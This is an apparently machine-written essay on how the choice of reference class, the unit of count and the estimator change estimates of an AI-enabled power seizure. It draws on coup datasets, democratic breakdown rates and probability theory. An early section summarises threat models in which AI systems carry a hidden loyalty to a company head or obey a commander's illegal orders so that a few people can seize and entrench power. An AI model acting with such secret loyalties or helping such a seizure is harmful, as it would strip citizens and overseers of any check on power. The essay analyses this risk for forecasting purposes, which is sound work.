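# How the Choice of Reference Class Changes Estimates of AI-Enabled Power Seizure

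## The question and the reference class problem

An AI-enabled power seizure is an event in which one person or a small group uses advanced artificial intelligence to take lasting, unchecked control of one or more states. None has ever happened, so a forecaster estimating the probability of one has to start from events that look comparable, such as coups, elected presidents making themselves dictators, or conquests by small armies. The estimate depends heavily on which events the forecaster chooses. Counting coups in every kind of state can give a probability near one half over thirty years. The careers charity 80,000 Hours points out in *Extreme power concentration* that coups almost never happen in mature democracies, so counting only those states gives a probability near zero over the same period.

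Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the fullest account of how such a seizure might happen. They expect the attempt to come from military officials, heads of state or the leaders of the companies and projects that build the most capable AI. On the military route, a commander or head of state gains drones and robots that obey him even when his orders are illegal, and uses them to take the government by force. On the executive route, a sitting leader fills government offices with AI systems loyal to him, uses them for surveillance, censorship and the pursuit of opponents, and removes every check on his power. On the company route, the head of an AI developer hides a loyalty to himself in systems that the armed forces later adopt, or keeps the strongest systems for private use and has them design weapons or break into military networks.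 All three routes depend on AI doing work that plotters have always needed other people to do.

To compare one set of past events with another, a forecaster has to ask the same question of each. The question here is how likely it is that, within thirty years, a small group will use AI to take lasting control of the government of a rich democracy that leads in AI. At present that mainly means the United States. Davidson and his co-authors focus on the leading country because whoever seized it might go on to dominate the rest of the world, and might use AI systems to stay in power indefinitely. The probability is unconditional, so it has to account for the possibility that AI never becomes strong enough to make such a seizure possible.

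The word "lasting" makes the thirty-year question awkward. Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* splits the worst outcome into three parts: an actor acquires power through AI, uses it to disempower a majority of people, and entrenches the result so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. The thirty-year question includes the entrenchment but not the global scale. A seizure of one government could satisfy the question and still fall well short of the outcome Stead and Hobbs describe because, as 80,000 Hours also observes, no single government today makes all the important decisions about the future.

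### Outside and inside views

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster groups with a new case to estimate its probability. The base rate is how often the event happened in that class per unit of exposure, such as the number of coups per country per year.

The method goes back to *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977), a report for the US defence research agency that distinguished two kinds of information. A publisher's knowledge of a new novel's author, style and plot is singular information, while knowledge of how novels sell in general is distributional information, or base-rate data. Kahneman and Tversky found that people rely on singular information even when they have little of it. They called forecasting from the parts of the case at hand the "internal approach", and forecasting from how such cases usually turn out the "external approach". Forecasters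 now call these the inside view and the outside view. EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* illustrates the distinction with the planning of a school curriculum, an example from a 1993 paper by Kahneman and Dan Lovallo.

Kahneman took that example from his own experience on a team writing a textbook. The team had just guessed that it would need about two years when he asked its curriculum expert how other teams had fared. *The outside view* reports that the expert recalled about 40% never finishing and the rest taking seven to ten years, and rated this team slightly below average. The book took eight years, and nobody ever used it. The expert had known about the other teams but had still made a guess similar to everyone else's.

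Kahneman and Tversky wanted forecasters to use both the class average and their own impression of the case. The prediction should fall between the two, and closer to the average the less predictable the outcome is. Where impressions have no predictive value, the class average is the best guess for every case. This is sensible advice, but it makes forecasts depend most on the class average when prediction is hardest, so an error in choosing the class then carries over almost fully into the forecast.

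Kahneman and Tversky saw that choosing a reference class can be difficult. For a book's sales, the class might be other books by the same author, books on the same topic, or hardcover novels in general. The broadest class gives the most stable statistics but may be too mixed to mean much. The author's own books are the most natural comparison, but there are few of them, and the new one may well sell outside their range. Kahneman and Tversky thought books on the same topic might be the best compromise. They also allowed that some problems are "essentially unique", with little or no relevant record, and gave as examples the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 and the date of a cure for leukaemia. Much of the disagreement among forecasters is about whether an AI-enabled power seizure has a relevant record, as book sales do, or is essentially unique, like the leukaemia cure.

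### One case, many base rates

Thorn illustrates the problem in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* with the question of whether Robert, who lives in an apartment building, owns a car. Robert has a south-facing apartment, and 60% of the people in south-facing apartments own cars. He also lives on the third floor, where 40% do. The rate among people in south-facing apartments on the third floor is unknown.

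The two percentages need not put any limit on the missing one. Suppose that fifty people live in south-facing apartments, thirty of them with cars, and that fifty live on the third floor, twenty of them with cars. Ten people, including Robert, belong to both groups. All ten could own cars, in which case twenty of the other forty people in south-facing apartments and ten of the other forty on the third floor would own one. It is also possible that none of the ten owns a car. Both base rates are accurate, but the rate for the group that fits Robert best could be anything from zero to 100%.

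The English logician John Venn described the reference class problem in a book on probability first published in 1866. Any individual thing, he argued, has indefinitely many attributes and so belongs to indefinitely many classes, and logic alone gives no reason to prefer one of them. Venn thought the problem was mild when each class is contained in the next, as with Englishmen, humans and mammals. In that case, the forecaster uses the narrowest class that still has enough cases to give a stable average.

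The problem is worse when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. Venn imagined that nine in ten Englishmen suffer from living in Madeira and that nine in ten consumptives benefit from it, which leaves it unclear whether a consumptive Englishman should go. Venn said that in practice we would use the figure for consumptives, because the state of a man's lungs probably has more to do with his health than his birthplace has. But he added that this judgement is a belief about causes and can't be found in either set of statistics.

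In 1949, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest reference class for which reliable statistics exist. This rule works well for life insurance, but it fails when a case belongs to two classes and nobody has data on their overlap. Thorn reports that Reichenbach accepted this limit and held that such cases had no formal solution and could only be addressed by gathering more data about the overlap.

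This rule can't produce an estimate for a power seizure. The narrowest class anyone would want is rich democracies in which a small group commanded AI far beyond everyone else's, and it has no completed cases. Narrowing the class further doesn't help, because the narrowest possible class contains only the case in question. Its frequency is either zero or one, and nobody will know which until the thirty years are over.

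Thorn thinks Reichenbach gave up too soon. His proposal is to form every possible pair of one south-facing resident and one third-floor resident, and to keep only the pairs whose members match, both with cars or both without. Robert, paired with himself, belongs among them. If r₁ and r₂ are the two base rates, the share of matching pairs that own cars is

r₁r₂ / (r₁r₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)).

For Robert that comes to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.24), or one half, which is a reasonable result when two classes point equally strongly in opposite directions. The formula gives odd results for rare events, because it treats one half as the neutral value and anything below that as evidence against the event. Two classes that each show a rate of 10% combine to give about 1.2%. If the event happens about 10% of the time in general, neither class adds any information, and the estimate should stay at 10%. Seizures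 of power in stable states are rare, so applying the formula to them would lower the estimate even if neither class provided evidence against a seizure.

### Does a different theory of probability help?

In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argues that the problem affects versions of every major interpretation of probability, not only the frequency interpretation. A forecaster who says "5%" and means a degree of belief may therefore still face it, even though the forecast makes no claim about any class. In the classical interpretation, probability is the share of equally possible cases in which an outcome occurs, which depends on how one divides up the cases. In the logical interpretation, it is the support that evidence lends to a hypothesis, which varies with the evidence one includes. In the propensity interpretation, it is the tendency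 of a set-up to produce an outcome, which depends on the features one counts as part of the set-up.

Subjectivists have the best chance of avoiding the reference class problem, and Hájek grants that some of them do. If degrees of belief only have to be consistent with one another, no reference class is needed, but then 5% and 50% are equally acceptable and neither is much use to someone making a decision. Subjectivists who add that beliefs ought to follow known frequencies must again decide which frequencies to use. Hájek concludes that the problem affects exactly those theories that are informative enough to guide reasoning and action.

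Hájek's own proposal is to treat conditional probability as basic. Textbooks usually start from the plain probability of an event and define conditional probability from it, as P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B). On Hájek's view, "the probability that Robert owns a car" is an unfinished phrase, like "Robert is taller than". The probability is 0.6 given that he faces south and 0.4 given that he lives on the third floor. These statements don't conflict, just as Robert can be taller than one neighbour and shorter than another. This dissolves what Hájek calls the metaphysical problem of which number is the real one. He concedes that an epistemological problem remains, because someone who has to act still needs to know which condition to act on.

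The same holds for the thirty-year question. A low probability given that a country is a rich democracy and a high one given that a few people hold an overwhelming technical advantage can both be correct. In a 2023 interview discussed in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), Kahneman recommended trying several reference classes and thinking harder if they disagree.

### Reference class tennis

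People arguing about a forecast seldom try several reference classes. Each side tends to answer the other's class with one that favours its own conclusion, a kind of dispute now called reference class tennis. The complaint predates the term and appears in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, an October 2005 exchange on the extropy-chat mailing list. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2005) told the economist Robin Hanson that no outside view of AI's arrival was possible. He wrote that an outside view needs data close to independent draws from one unchanging process, and that people tend to choose their analogies after they have decided on the result. Hanson (2005) replied that useful comparisons need nothing so strict, and proposed the class of past occasions on which someone had predicted an event and said that nothing earlier resembled it.

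The earliest traceable use of the phrase is in a comment by Yudkowsky on the forum LessWrong, under a post of 25 November 2009 called *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, by a contributor called taw. Yudkowsky didn't explain the phrase, so he may have been using it for some time. The post made the same point using climate scientists as its example. In it, taw thought they were very probably right if classed with mainstream science, but much less likely to be right if classed with highly politicised sciences or with scientists who predict doom, and could find no clear criterion for picking the right class. Another commenter asked whether a bear is dangerous, given that most land mammals are not and most carnivorous predators are, and taw answered that most carnivorous predators are tiny insects.

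Yudkowsky developed the charge in early 2010 in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, which discussed self-improving AI. Hanson had placed it in a series with animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which had brought faster growth, and extrapolated to an economy that doubles every week or two. taw had placed it among beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which, by taw's count, had come true. Yudkowsky's own candidate class had two members, the origin of life and the shift from evolution to human design, and implied that anyone who expects continuity will look absurdly cautious. The three classes lead to incompatible forecasts, and the method itself offers no way to choose among them.

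Yudkowsky said the outside view works only when the new case resembles past cases as closely as they resemble each other. Students' predictions of when they will finish their homework pass this test. He thought forecasts about AI fail it, so he preferred to reason about causes in that case and accept vague conclusions. Hanson objected that reasoning about causes also relies on abstractions, that the inside and outside views differ only in degree, and that people should compare the track records of the abstractions they use. taw estimated that even a fairly bad outside view beats the best inside view anyone can realistically expect.

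The participants in this exchange may not have had the evidence to settle it. Hanson wanted a data set of old disputes, coded by style of argument and by who proved right. Yudkowsky's test seems sound but limited, and none of the classes available for an AI-enabled power seizure passes it. But a class can fail by a little or by a lot, and people also use reasoning about causes to tell better classes from worse ones, as Venn's example of the consumptive shows. taw noted that the problem disappears if the parties agree on their classes in advance, as planners can for the costs of public works. Nobody has arranged such an agreement for AI-enabled power seizures, so the next best option is to set out the serious candidates before working out what any of them implies.

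### The candidate classes

The broadest candidate is coups in all states, where a coup is an illegal, overt attempt by the military or other state elites to remove the sitting executive. Coups in rich democracies are a narrower class, drawn from the countries most like the one in the question. Someone who expects the danger to come from a sitting leader will prefer the class of elected leaders who dismantled the checks on their own power, whether in one illegal act or gradually and often by legal steps. Hegemonic bids, in which one state tries to dominate all the others in its system, are relevant to the fear that whoever controls the leading AI power could come to control its rivals. Small forces that conquered large societies, as the Spanish did in Mexico and Peru, matter to anyone who thinks a large enough advantage lets a few people overcome millions. Technological monopolies are relevant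 because a group that relies on exclusive access to the best AI keeps its advantage only until others catch up.

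## Defining the event, the unit of count and the time period

Two forecasters who agree on a reference class can still get very different probabilities from it if one counts every attempted coup and the other only successful ones, or if one divides by years and the other by attempts. These choices are best made before looking at the data, because afterwards a forecaster knows which answer each choice gives.

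### What counts as the event

Lists of coups usually include failed attempts. The political scientists Powell and Thyne, whose list goes back to 1950, count an attempt as successful if the plotters or their agents hold power for at least seven days. The Center for Systemic Peace requires at least a month of effective authority. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* also includes conspiracies that never became attempts, and it classes only 472 of its 1,161 events as realised coups.

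The definition also limits who can count as a plotter. A coup has to come from inside the state and target its sitting leader, which rules out both the head of an AI company and a president who removes the checks on his own power. A count of coups therefore covers only one of the three routes that Forethought describes, in which officers and officials act against their own leader. Estimates for the other two routes need different reference classes.

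Seven days and a month are both far too short to count as "lasting". Stead and Hobbs list what has limited rulers until now: they depended on generals and officials who could turn on them, they needed the population's labour, they faced pressure from foreign rivals, and they died. No past ruler escaped all of these limits, so no past case meets the full standard of entrenchment. A forecaster has to use a weaker test, such as whether the group still governed without checks five years later. The share of successful seizures that pass such a test needs its own estimate, which may be the one AI would change most.

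Some events are also hard to date. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson describes a takeover by a sitting leader as less discrete than a military coup. If a president spends eight years weakening the courts and the press, the forecaster needs a rule, fixed in advance, for which year to record as the date of the seizure and whether to count a case that is still under way.

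The last choice is which territory the event covers. The thirty-year question concerns one country. Forethought's Rose Hadshar, interviewed by Zershaaneh Qureshi, describes a larger event in which a small elite gains de facto control over global political and economic decisions, possibly gradually. The probability of a power seizure in at least one of the leading AI countries can't be lower than the probability for any one of them, and it is often much higher.

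### From a count to a probability

Dividing the number of events by the exposure gives the hazard, which is the chance that the event happens in one period given that it hasn't happened yet:

h = events / exposure.

A state gets through one period with probability 1 − h, and through n periods in a row with probability (1 − h)ⁿ. The chance of at least one event in n periods is therefore

1 − (1 − h)ⁿ.

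Exposure should include only periods in which the event could have happened. If a dictator seized a democracy in 1960 and ruled until 1990, those thirty years shouldn't count as years in which a democracy was at risk, because including them would make the estimated hazard too low.

Multiplying the yearly terms together assumes that the years are independent, so what happens in one doesn't change the odds in the next. Using the same h for every year assumes a constant hazard. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) compares a constant hazard to radioactive decay, where an atom's chance of decaying in the next minute doesn't depend on how long it has lasted. If states faced a constant hazard, a democracy two centuries old would be as likely to fall this year as one founded last year, which few political scientists would accept.

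Pooling countries with different hazards causes a related problem. Suppose half the states in a class have a hazard of 2% a year and the other half have none. The pooled hazard is 1% a year, which gives a 26% risk over thirty years, but the true risk is 45% for each state in the risky half and zero for the rest. As Ord notes, the pool's hazard also appears to fall over time, even if no member's hazard changes, because the risky members drop out first. Real differences between countries can be large. Treisman (2021), in *Is democracy in danger?*, estimated a hazard of democratic breakdown for the United States far below that of any democracy that has failed.

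Hazards also change over time. Good Authority's *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017?* forecast about five attempts for that year but warned that this was probably too high, because the model relied heavily on data from a period when coups were more common. For AI-enabled seizures, a past rate could instead be too low. Those who worry about such seizures expect AI to raise the hazard, and a past rate can't include that increase.

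### One invented record, counted four ways

These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. Twenty countries, each observed for 50 years, give 1,000 country-years. In that time, plotters made 25 attempts to seize power, 10 of which succeeded. The countries had 250 leader-terms of four years each.

| Unit of exposure | Successes / exposure | Rate | Chance over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
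| Country-year | 10 / 1,000 | 1% | 26% for one country |
| Leader-term | 10 / 250 | 4% | 26% for one country |
| Attempt | 10 / 25 | 40% | 26% for one country, after adding the frequency of attempts |
| World-year | 10 / 50 | 0.2 events a year | over 99% for at least one of the twenty |

The first row uses the formula directly, which gives 1 − 0.99³⁰ = 26%. Multiplying 1% by 30 gives 30%, or 30 expected events per hundred countries if a country could suffer more than one. The two figures are close for small hazards, but the difference grows as the hazard or the period increases.

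If the risks in three such countries are independent, the chance that at least one falls is 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60%. If the three always fell together, the chance would be 26%. For countries competing to build the same technology, the chance is probably between these two figures, since an advance that helps plotters in one country is likely to reach the others.

Thirty years contain seven and a half four-year leader-terms, and 1 − 0.96⁷·⁵ is again 26%. The two methods agree only if terms in the new country are as long as the old ones. If its leaders serve eight years, and each new leader has a 4% chance of being someone who seizes power, thirty years bring fewer than four leaders and a probability of about 14%. If the danger instead grows with time in office, the figure stays at 26%. Choosing a unit therefore means making an assumption about where the risk comes from.

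To estimate the chance of a seizure over thirty years, a forecaster needs to know how often people try as well as how often attempts succeed. Here the chance of an attempt is 2.5% a year and 40% of attempts succeed, which gives the same 1% annual hazard as before. Estimating the two rates separately takes more work, but it lets the forecaster change one at a time. If AI doubled the success rate to 80% without changing the number of attempts, the annual hazard would be 2% and the thirty-year chance 45%. If AI also led more people to try, the forecaster could raise the attempt rate too. To account for persistence, the forecaster multiplies the hazard by the share of seizures that last. If only four of the ten successful seizures lasted, the original 1% hazard falls to 0.4% a year for a lasting seizure, or 11% over thirty years.

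World-years are suited to estimating whether an event will happen anywhere. If twenty countries together have averaged 0.2 events a year, another event among them is almost certain within three decades at that rate, but we can't tell from the rate which country it will happen in.

### Classes with no events

In some reference classes the event has never happened, so h is zero and the formula gives a probability of zero however long the period. Statisticians have several ways to avoid this result, and the resulting estimates differ by more than one might expect.

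Suppose, again with invented numbers, that thirty rich democracies went fifty years without a seizure, which makes 1,500 country-years. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of an event in the next trial as (S + 1) / (T + 2), where S is the number of events in T trials. It assumes that every hazard between zero and one was equally likely before any data. Here it gives 1/1,502 a year, or about 2% over thirty years. The Jeffreys prior puts more weight on hazards near zero and near one, and in effect adds half an event where Laplace's rule adds a whole one. It gives 0.5/1,501 a year, or about 1% over thirty years.

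The "rule of three" instead gives the highest hazard that is still reasonably compatible with a record with no events. This is the h that solves (1 − h)ⁿ = 0.05, which is about 3/n, or here 0.2% a year and just under 6% over thirty years. It is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, so the best estimate should be well below it.

People often use the bound as an estimate anyway, because it seems cautious. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) describe how one author's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders. The programme had given about 13,000 correct negatives and no false positives. Using the rule of three for the false-positive rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. Their best estimate of that rate was lower, which raised the chance to 5.3%. Drug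 regulators face a similar problem. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make a side effect nobody has observed look more common than it is.

A deeper objection to both Laplace's rule and the Jeffreys prior is that they put half of their initial weight on hazards above 50%, when nobody thinks a rich democracy is more likely than not to fall each year. Winkler and colleagues recommend basing the prior on what is already known. In their example, an established X-ray contrast agent causes a serious reaction in 1.5 patients per thousand, and none of the first 167 patients given a new agent has one. The rule of three puts the upper bound for the new agent at 1.8%. A prior centred on the old agent's record gives a best estimate of 0.022%, about eighty times lower.

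The LessWrong post *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* raises the same problem with forecasts of unprecedented events. Two countries had nuclear weapons by the end of 1949, and the rule would have given a 50% chance of nuclear war in 1950. The post suggests basing the probability for the first period, 1/M, on comparable cases or common sense instead. After N periods without the event, the estimate becomes 1/(N + M). (The post's main text has an extra 2 in the denominator, but its footnote implies this form.) If a forecaster judges that 1/1,000 was a reasonable starting probability, 1,500 country-years without the event reduce it to 1/2,500, or about 1.2% over thirty years.

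Laplace's rule also gives different answers for different units of time. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists whose region has had no earthquake for a decade. One treats the decade as a single trial and puts the chance of a quake in the next decade at one third. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 10/21, or 48%. Sevilla and Erdil's replacement sets the chance of no event during a further time t, after a time T without one, at

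(1 + t/T)⁻¹.

This gives the seismologists 50% whichever unit they use. For any one of the thirty democracies it gives 2%, the same as Laplace's rule, because thirty years is short compared with 1,500 country-years. But it gives a 37.5% chance that at least one of the thirty will fall in the next thirty years, which seems high for something that hasn't happened in fifty years. Sevilla and Erdil acknowledge that their formula still adds one imaginary event and performs badly where there is good reason to expect a long wait.

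Before choosing an estimator, a forecaster should ask how much evidence a count of zero provides. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* (2007), a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, in how many patients and for how long. For democracies, one would also ask whether anyone had the means to seize power during the years counted, when nobody had advanced AI. Consecutive years in one country share a constitution, an army and often a leader, so 1,500 country-years contain less information than 1,500 independent trials would.

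### Annual rates and one-off transitions

An annual hazard suits a danger that is always present. The EA Forum entry *State vs. step risk* distinguishes state risks, which accumulate for as long as the world stays in some condition, from step risks, which come from the transition to a new condition. The distinction appears to originate with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An asteroid strike is a state risk because the chance of being hit grows with time. The entry gives AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk.

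If the danger of an AI-enabled seizure comes mainly from the arrival of AI strong enough to replace soldiers and officials, the estimate should multiply the chance *a* that such AI arrives within thirty years by the chance *q* that someone uses the transition to seize power. With invented values of 80% and 5%, the estimate is 4%. A constant hazard of 0.14% a year gives the same thirty-year total but would mislead over other periods. Over sixty years it gives almost 8%, although a single transition with a 5% risk can never contribute more than 5%. It would also give 0.14% for the coming year even if everyone knew that the transition was about to happen.

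Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* forecasts the arrival of human-level AI with a generalised version of Laplace's rule. The user has to specify a start date, a definition of a trial, the probability of success in the first trial and a number of imaginary past successes. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* summarises the method by treating each calendar year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. A forecaster can therefore use yearly trials for the timing and a single probability for the transition itself.

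Treating AI purely as a step may be too simple. Nuclear weapons arrived once, but the danger that someone will use them has lasted ever since. If armies keep robots that obey a single commander, every new commander gets an opportunity. A mixed model adds a continuing hazard h for the m years that remain after the transition:

a × [1 − (1 − q)(1 − h)ᵐ].

With the same a and q, a hazard of 0.2% and twenty remaining years, the total rises from 4% to 7%. How much each part contributes is a substantive question about AI, on which people disagree. If the danger is mostly in the transition, safeguards matter most during a few critical years, whereas a continuing hazard requires lasting institutions.

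Counting by transitions also leaves very few cases. If none of twenty past technological transitions had led to a seizure of the relevant kind, the probability for the next one would be 4.5% under Laplace's rule and 2.4% under the Jeffreys prior, with a 95% upper bound of about 14%. (The shortcut 3/n for the upper bound is reliable only above about thirty cases.) The estimate therefore depends largely on the starting assumptions. The per-transition unit probably fits AI better than country-years do, but a forecaster who adopts it gives up most of the statistical evidence.

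### How mistakes show in the finished estimate

Mixing up units is the easiest mistake to detect. If someone gives a country a 40% chance of a seizure in thirty years, and also 40% in ten years, the figure is probably a success rate per attempt. Multiplying the rate by the number of country-years in the record, then comparing the result with the actual count, catches other cases. For example, applying the world rate of 0.2 events a year to a single country implies 200 successful seizures in the invented record's 1,000 country-years, when there were ten.

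The same check shows when attempts have been counted as successes. Dividing all 25 attempts by 1,000 country-years gives a hazard of 2.5% and a thirty-year chance of 53%, which is twice the correct chance. The implied number of successful seizures is then 25, the same as the total number of attempts.

A start date can also distort an estimate, because people often begin a class with the event that made it famous. A record whose first year is also the year of its first case may have this problem. Sevilla and Erdil advise leaving that first event out of the count, since a record that starts with an event is certain to contain one. If a hundred-year record opens with the first of its two events, the estimated chance of another within thirty years is 41% when the first is left out and 54% when both are counted. Both figures include one additional imaginary event, as Sevilla and Erdil recommend.

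Missing failures are harder to notice. Chroniclers of conquest, for example, had more reason to write about expeditions that won. If historians recorded all ten successes in the invented example but only two of the fifteen failures, the success rate per attempt would appear to be 83% instead of 40%. This error cancels out if the number of attempts comes from the same incomplete list, because twelve attempts at 83% still make ten successes. But it inflates the estimate when a forecaster takes the number of attempts from another source, such as a guess at how many generals or company heads will try to seize power with AI. Combining the 83% success rate with the true rate of 25 attempts per 1,000 country-years, for instance, raises the thirty-year chance from 26% to 47%.

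## Estimating from coups: all states, then rich democracies

Coups are the best-documented candidate class, because political scientists have been listing and rechecking them since the 1960s. But estimates for the thirty-year question still range from below 1% to about two in three, depending on which coups and which countries a forecaster counts.

### Two lists of coups

Powell and Thyne, in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, compiled their list of coups from fourteen older ones. After merging duplicates they had 1,259 alleged coups, nearly two thirds of which did not meet their definition. They found no evidence for 171, and another 167 never became open attempts. Most of those 167 were plots and rumours, which governments sometimes invent to justify a crackdown. Another 153 were rebel fighting, and 52 were power grabs by leaders already in office. The final list had 457 attempts,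 of which 227 succeeded.

The Cline Center's current version, 2.2.2, covers 1945 to early 2026 and lists 472 realised coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. The realised coups and failed attempts total 880, compared with 491 events on Powell and Thyne's list in 2023. Most of this gap comes from the definition, since the Cline Center also counts takeovers by rebels, popular revolts and illegal power grabs by sitting leaders. Its five extra years at the start explain little of the difference. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2023) lists 474 coups between 1950 and 2020, close to Powell and Thyne's count.

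The totals also change from one version to the next. An earlier Cline Center version, covering events to 2023, listed exactly 1,000 events, including 443 realised coups. The newer version lists 29 more realised coups, which is more than the world has had since then, so the researchers must have added or recoded older cases. Powell and Thyne added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026, before its outcome was clear, and warned that larger updates would bring "substantial revisions".

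### The figure for all states

*Leadership Transitions and Survival* reports 245 successful coups on Powell and Thyne's list from 1950 to 2024, and there have been a little over 12,000 country-years since 1950. The hazard is therefore about 2% per country per year, or 46% over thirty years. The coming revisions are unlikely to change this much, because adding or removing ten successes would move the thirty-year figure by only one or two percentage points.

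Changing the list of coups affects the estimate more. The Cline Center counts 472 realised coups over roughly 12,800 country-years, which gives a 3.7% chance of a coup per year and a 68% chance over thirty years. At the other extreme is Archigos, a data set that records how each national leader left office. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* reports that it has only about 145 irregular exits between 1945 and 2015, somewhat more than half of them coups. If there were around 80 coups, the thirty-year chance would be near 20%.

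All three figures are too high as estimates of the chance of a lasting seizure. Powell and Thyne count the 2005 coup in Mauritania as a success, although its leaders called elections and barred members of the armed forces from standing. Most successful coups in the decade after the Cold War also led to competitive elections within five years. If half of all successes lasted, the 46% estimate would fall to about 27%.

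Coups are also spread very unevenly. Up to 2010, attempts had taken place in 94 states, and more than two thirds of the attempts were in Africa and the Americas. Europe had twelve attempts, four of which succeeded. The all-states figure describes a country drawn at random from this record, and people asking about the United States don't think of it as a random draw.

### Recent years, then democracies

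Coups were most common in the mid-1960s. Twelve succeeded in 1963 and another twelve in 1966, each year about one for every ten states then independent. If 227 of the 245 successful coups came before 2011, only 18 came in the next fourteen years, or 0.7% per state per year. At that rate, a state's chance of a successful coup over thirty years is 18%. The rate fell mainly because there were fewer attempts, since those that were made often succeeded, including 12 of the 18 between 2003 and 2010.

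The figure rises when the class includes only democracies, at least in the older data. *Modernization* (Przeworski and Limongi, 1997) classified 135 countries as democracies or dictatorships in each year from about 1950 to 1990, and counted how often one turned into the other. Democracies broke down 39 times in 1,611 country-years, or 2.4% a year. Over thirty years that is 52%, which is higher than the chance of a successful coup in a state of any kind.

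Part of the explanation is that a democracy can break down without a coup. Treisman recorded how each of 195 breakdowns happened, counting cases in which a country lost its status as a democracy or as a "free" state. Coups caused 44% of the breakdowns in the Polity data, which score countries from −10 to +10 and go back to the early 1800s, and 23% of those in Freedom House's ratings, which begin in 1972. If coups caused half of Przeworski and Limongi's 39 breakdowns, the thirty-year chance of losing a democracy to a coup was about 31%. Elections alone seem to have given little protection.

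### How much income matters

In *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power*, Londregan and Poole (1990) studied 121 countries from 1950 to 1982 and found that coups were much less likely in richer countries. Przeworski and Limongi report that coups were 21 times as likely in the poorest countries in that sample as in the richest. The Globalist describes a classic study of the "coup trap" in which each doubling of income per person cut the chance of a successful coup by 40% to 70%, depending on the region.

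If a country with an eighth of the United States' income had the all-states hazard of 2% a year, the three doublings of income needed to reach the US level would reduce the hazard to between 0.43% and 0.05% a year, and the thirty-year chance to between 12% and just under 2%. This assumes that the pattern continues at incomes well above any in the 1982 data.

Przeworski and Limongi's counts show the same pattern for breakdowns of every kind. The thirty-year figures below are for a country that stays in one band and faces that band's annual rate every year.

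| Income per person (1985 dollars) | Breakdowns / democracy-years | Annual rate | Chance over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 9 / 72 | 12.5% | 98% |
| 1,001–2,000 | 14 / 245 | 5.7% | 83% |
| 2,001–4,000 | 12 / 334 | 3.6% | 67% |
| 4,001–6,000 | 3 / 220 | 1.4% | 34% |
| 6,001–7,000 | 1 / 121 | 0.8% | 22% |
| Above 7,000 | 0 / 619 | 0% | 5% by Laplace's rule |

The richest democracy to fall was Argentina, whose income was $6,055 in 1975. Above that level, 32 democracies had no breakdowns in 736 country-years. The United States had an income of $18,073 in 1990, about three times Argentina's. From this record, Laplace's rule gives a 4% chance of breakdown over thirty years, and the 95% upper bound is about 12%.

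The exact threshold is less reliable than the trend because it depends heavily on one country and could easily change. Argentina was the only democracy to fall with an income above $5,000, and it did so twice. Without Argentina, the threshold would have been about $2,000 lower, at Uruguay's income in 1973.

Przeworski and Limongi offer an explanation for the trend that they call plausible but hard to prove. Whoever wins a fight over dictatorship gets all of a country's income instead of a share, but the extra income is worth less to people who are already well off. Fighting also destroys capital, which a rich country takes longer to rebuild. If they are right, the protection that wealth gives democracies depends partly on seizures being destructive, and a bloodless seizure would avoid that destruction.

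### Treisman's estimates for the United States

Treisman (2023), in *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?*, concludes that the probability of a democratic breakdown in the United States is extremely low. He counts a breakdown when a country falls below a data set's threshold for democracy. He uses a survival model, which estimates how the risk of breakdown varies with a country's characteristics and with time. The predictors include income, economic growth, years of democracy, past breakdowns and how democratic the neighbouring countries are.

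In a 2021 draft of the article, Treisman estimated the annual hazard for recent years at 0.04% with the Polity data and 0.07% with V-Dem, a project that rates countries on many separate elements of democracy. The hazard was 0.00002% with the Lexical Index, which records whether countries hold competitive elections, and 0.6% for losing Freedom House's "free" status. If these hazards stayed constant for thirty years, the cumulative risks would be 1.2%, 2.1%, practically zero and 16.5%. The Freedom House figure is much higher partly because a country can drop from "free" to "partly free" and still be some way from dictatorship.

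Multiplying the thirty-year chance of democratic breakdown by the share of past breakdowns that coups caused gives a thirty-year chance of a coup of about 0.5% with Polity data and 4% with Freedom House data. Both estimates could be too high, since most of those coups took place in poorer and younger democracies.

Treisman also compared the United States with democracies that failed. On the Polity model, the hazard was 115 times as high in Germany in 1932 as in the United States in 2018, and 234 times as high in Chile in 1972. The American economy would have to shrink by about 62% in a year for the country to reach Chile's estimated hazard, which was still only 11%.

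The model is fairly good at identifying countries in danger. Treisman fitted it to V-Dem data up to 2017 and listed the twenty electoral democracies and the twenty liberal democracies most at risk. The lists included four of the seven electoral democracies that failed in 2019–20 and all four of the liberal democracies that were downgraded. This supports the model's ranking of countries, but it is much weaker evidence for a hazard of 0.04% rather than 0.2%, because telling the two apart would take thousands of country-years in very safe democracies.

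*Data Doesn't Rule Out Democratic Backsliding in the US*, a post on the blog Skeptonomics, makes this objection to an even more confident estimate. In 2020 Przeworski put the chance that either side would reject the result of a US election at 1 in 1.8 million. The post pools all democracies at least fifty years old and finds 1,076 country-years without a breakdown. That record is compatible with a breakdown risk of up to 0.34% a year, or 10% over thirty years.

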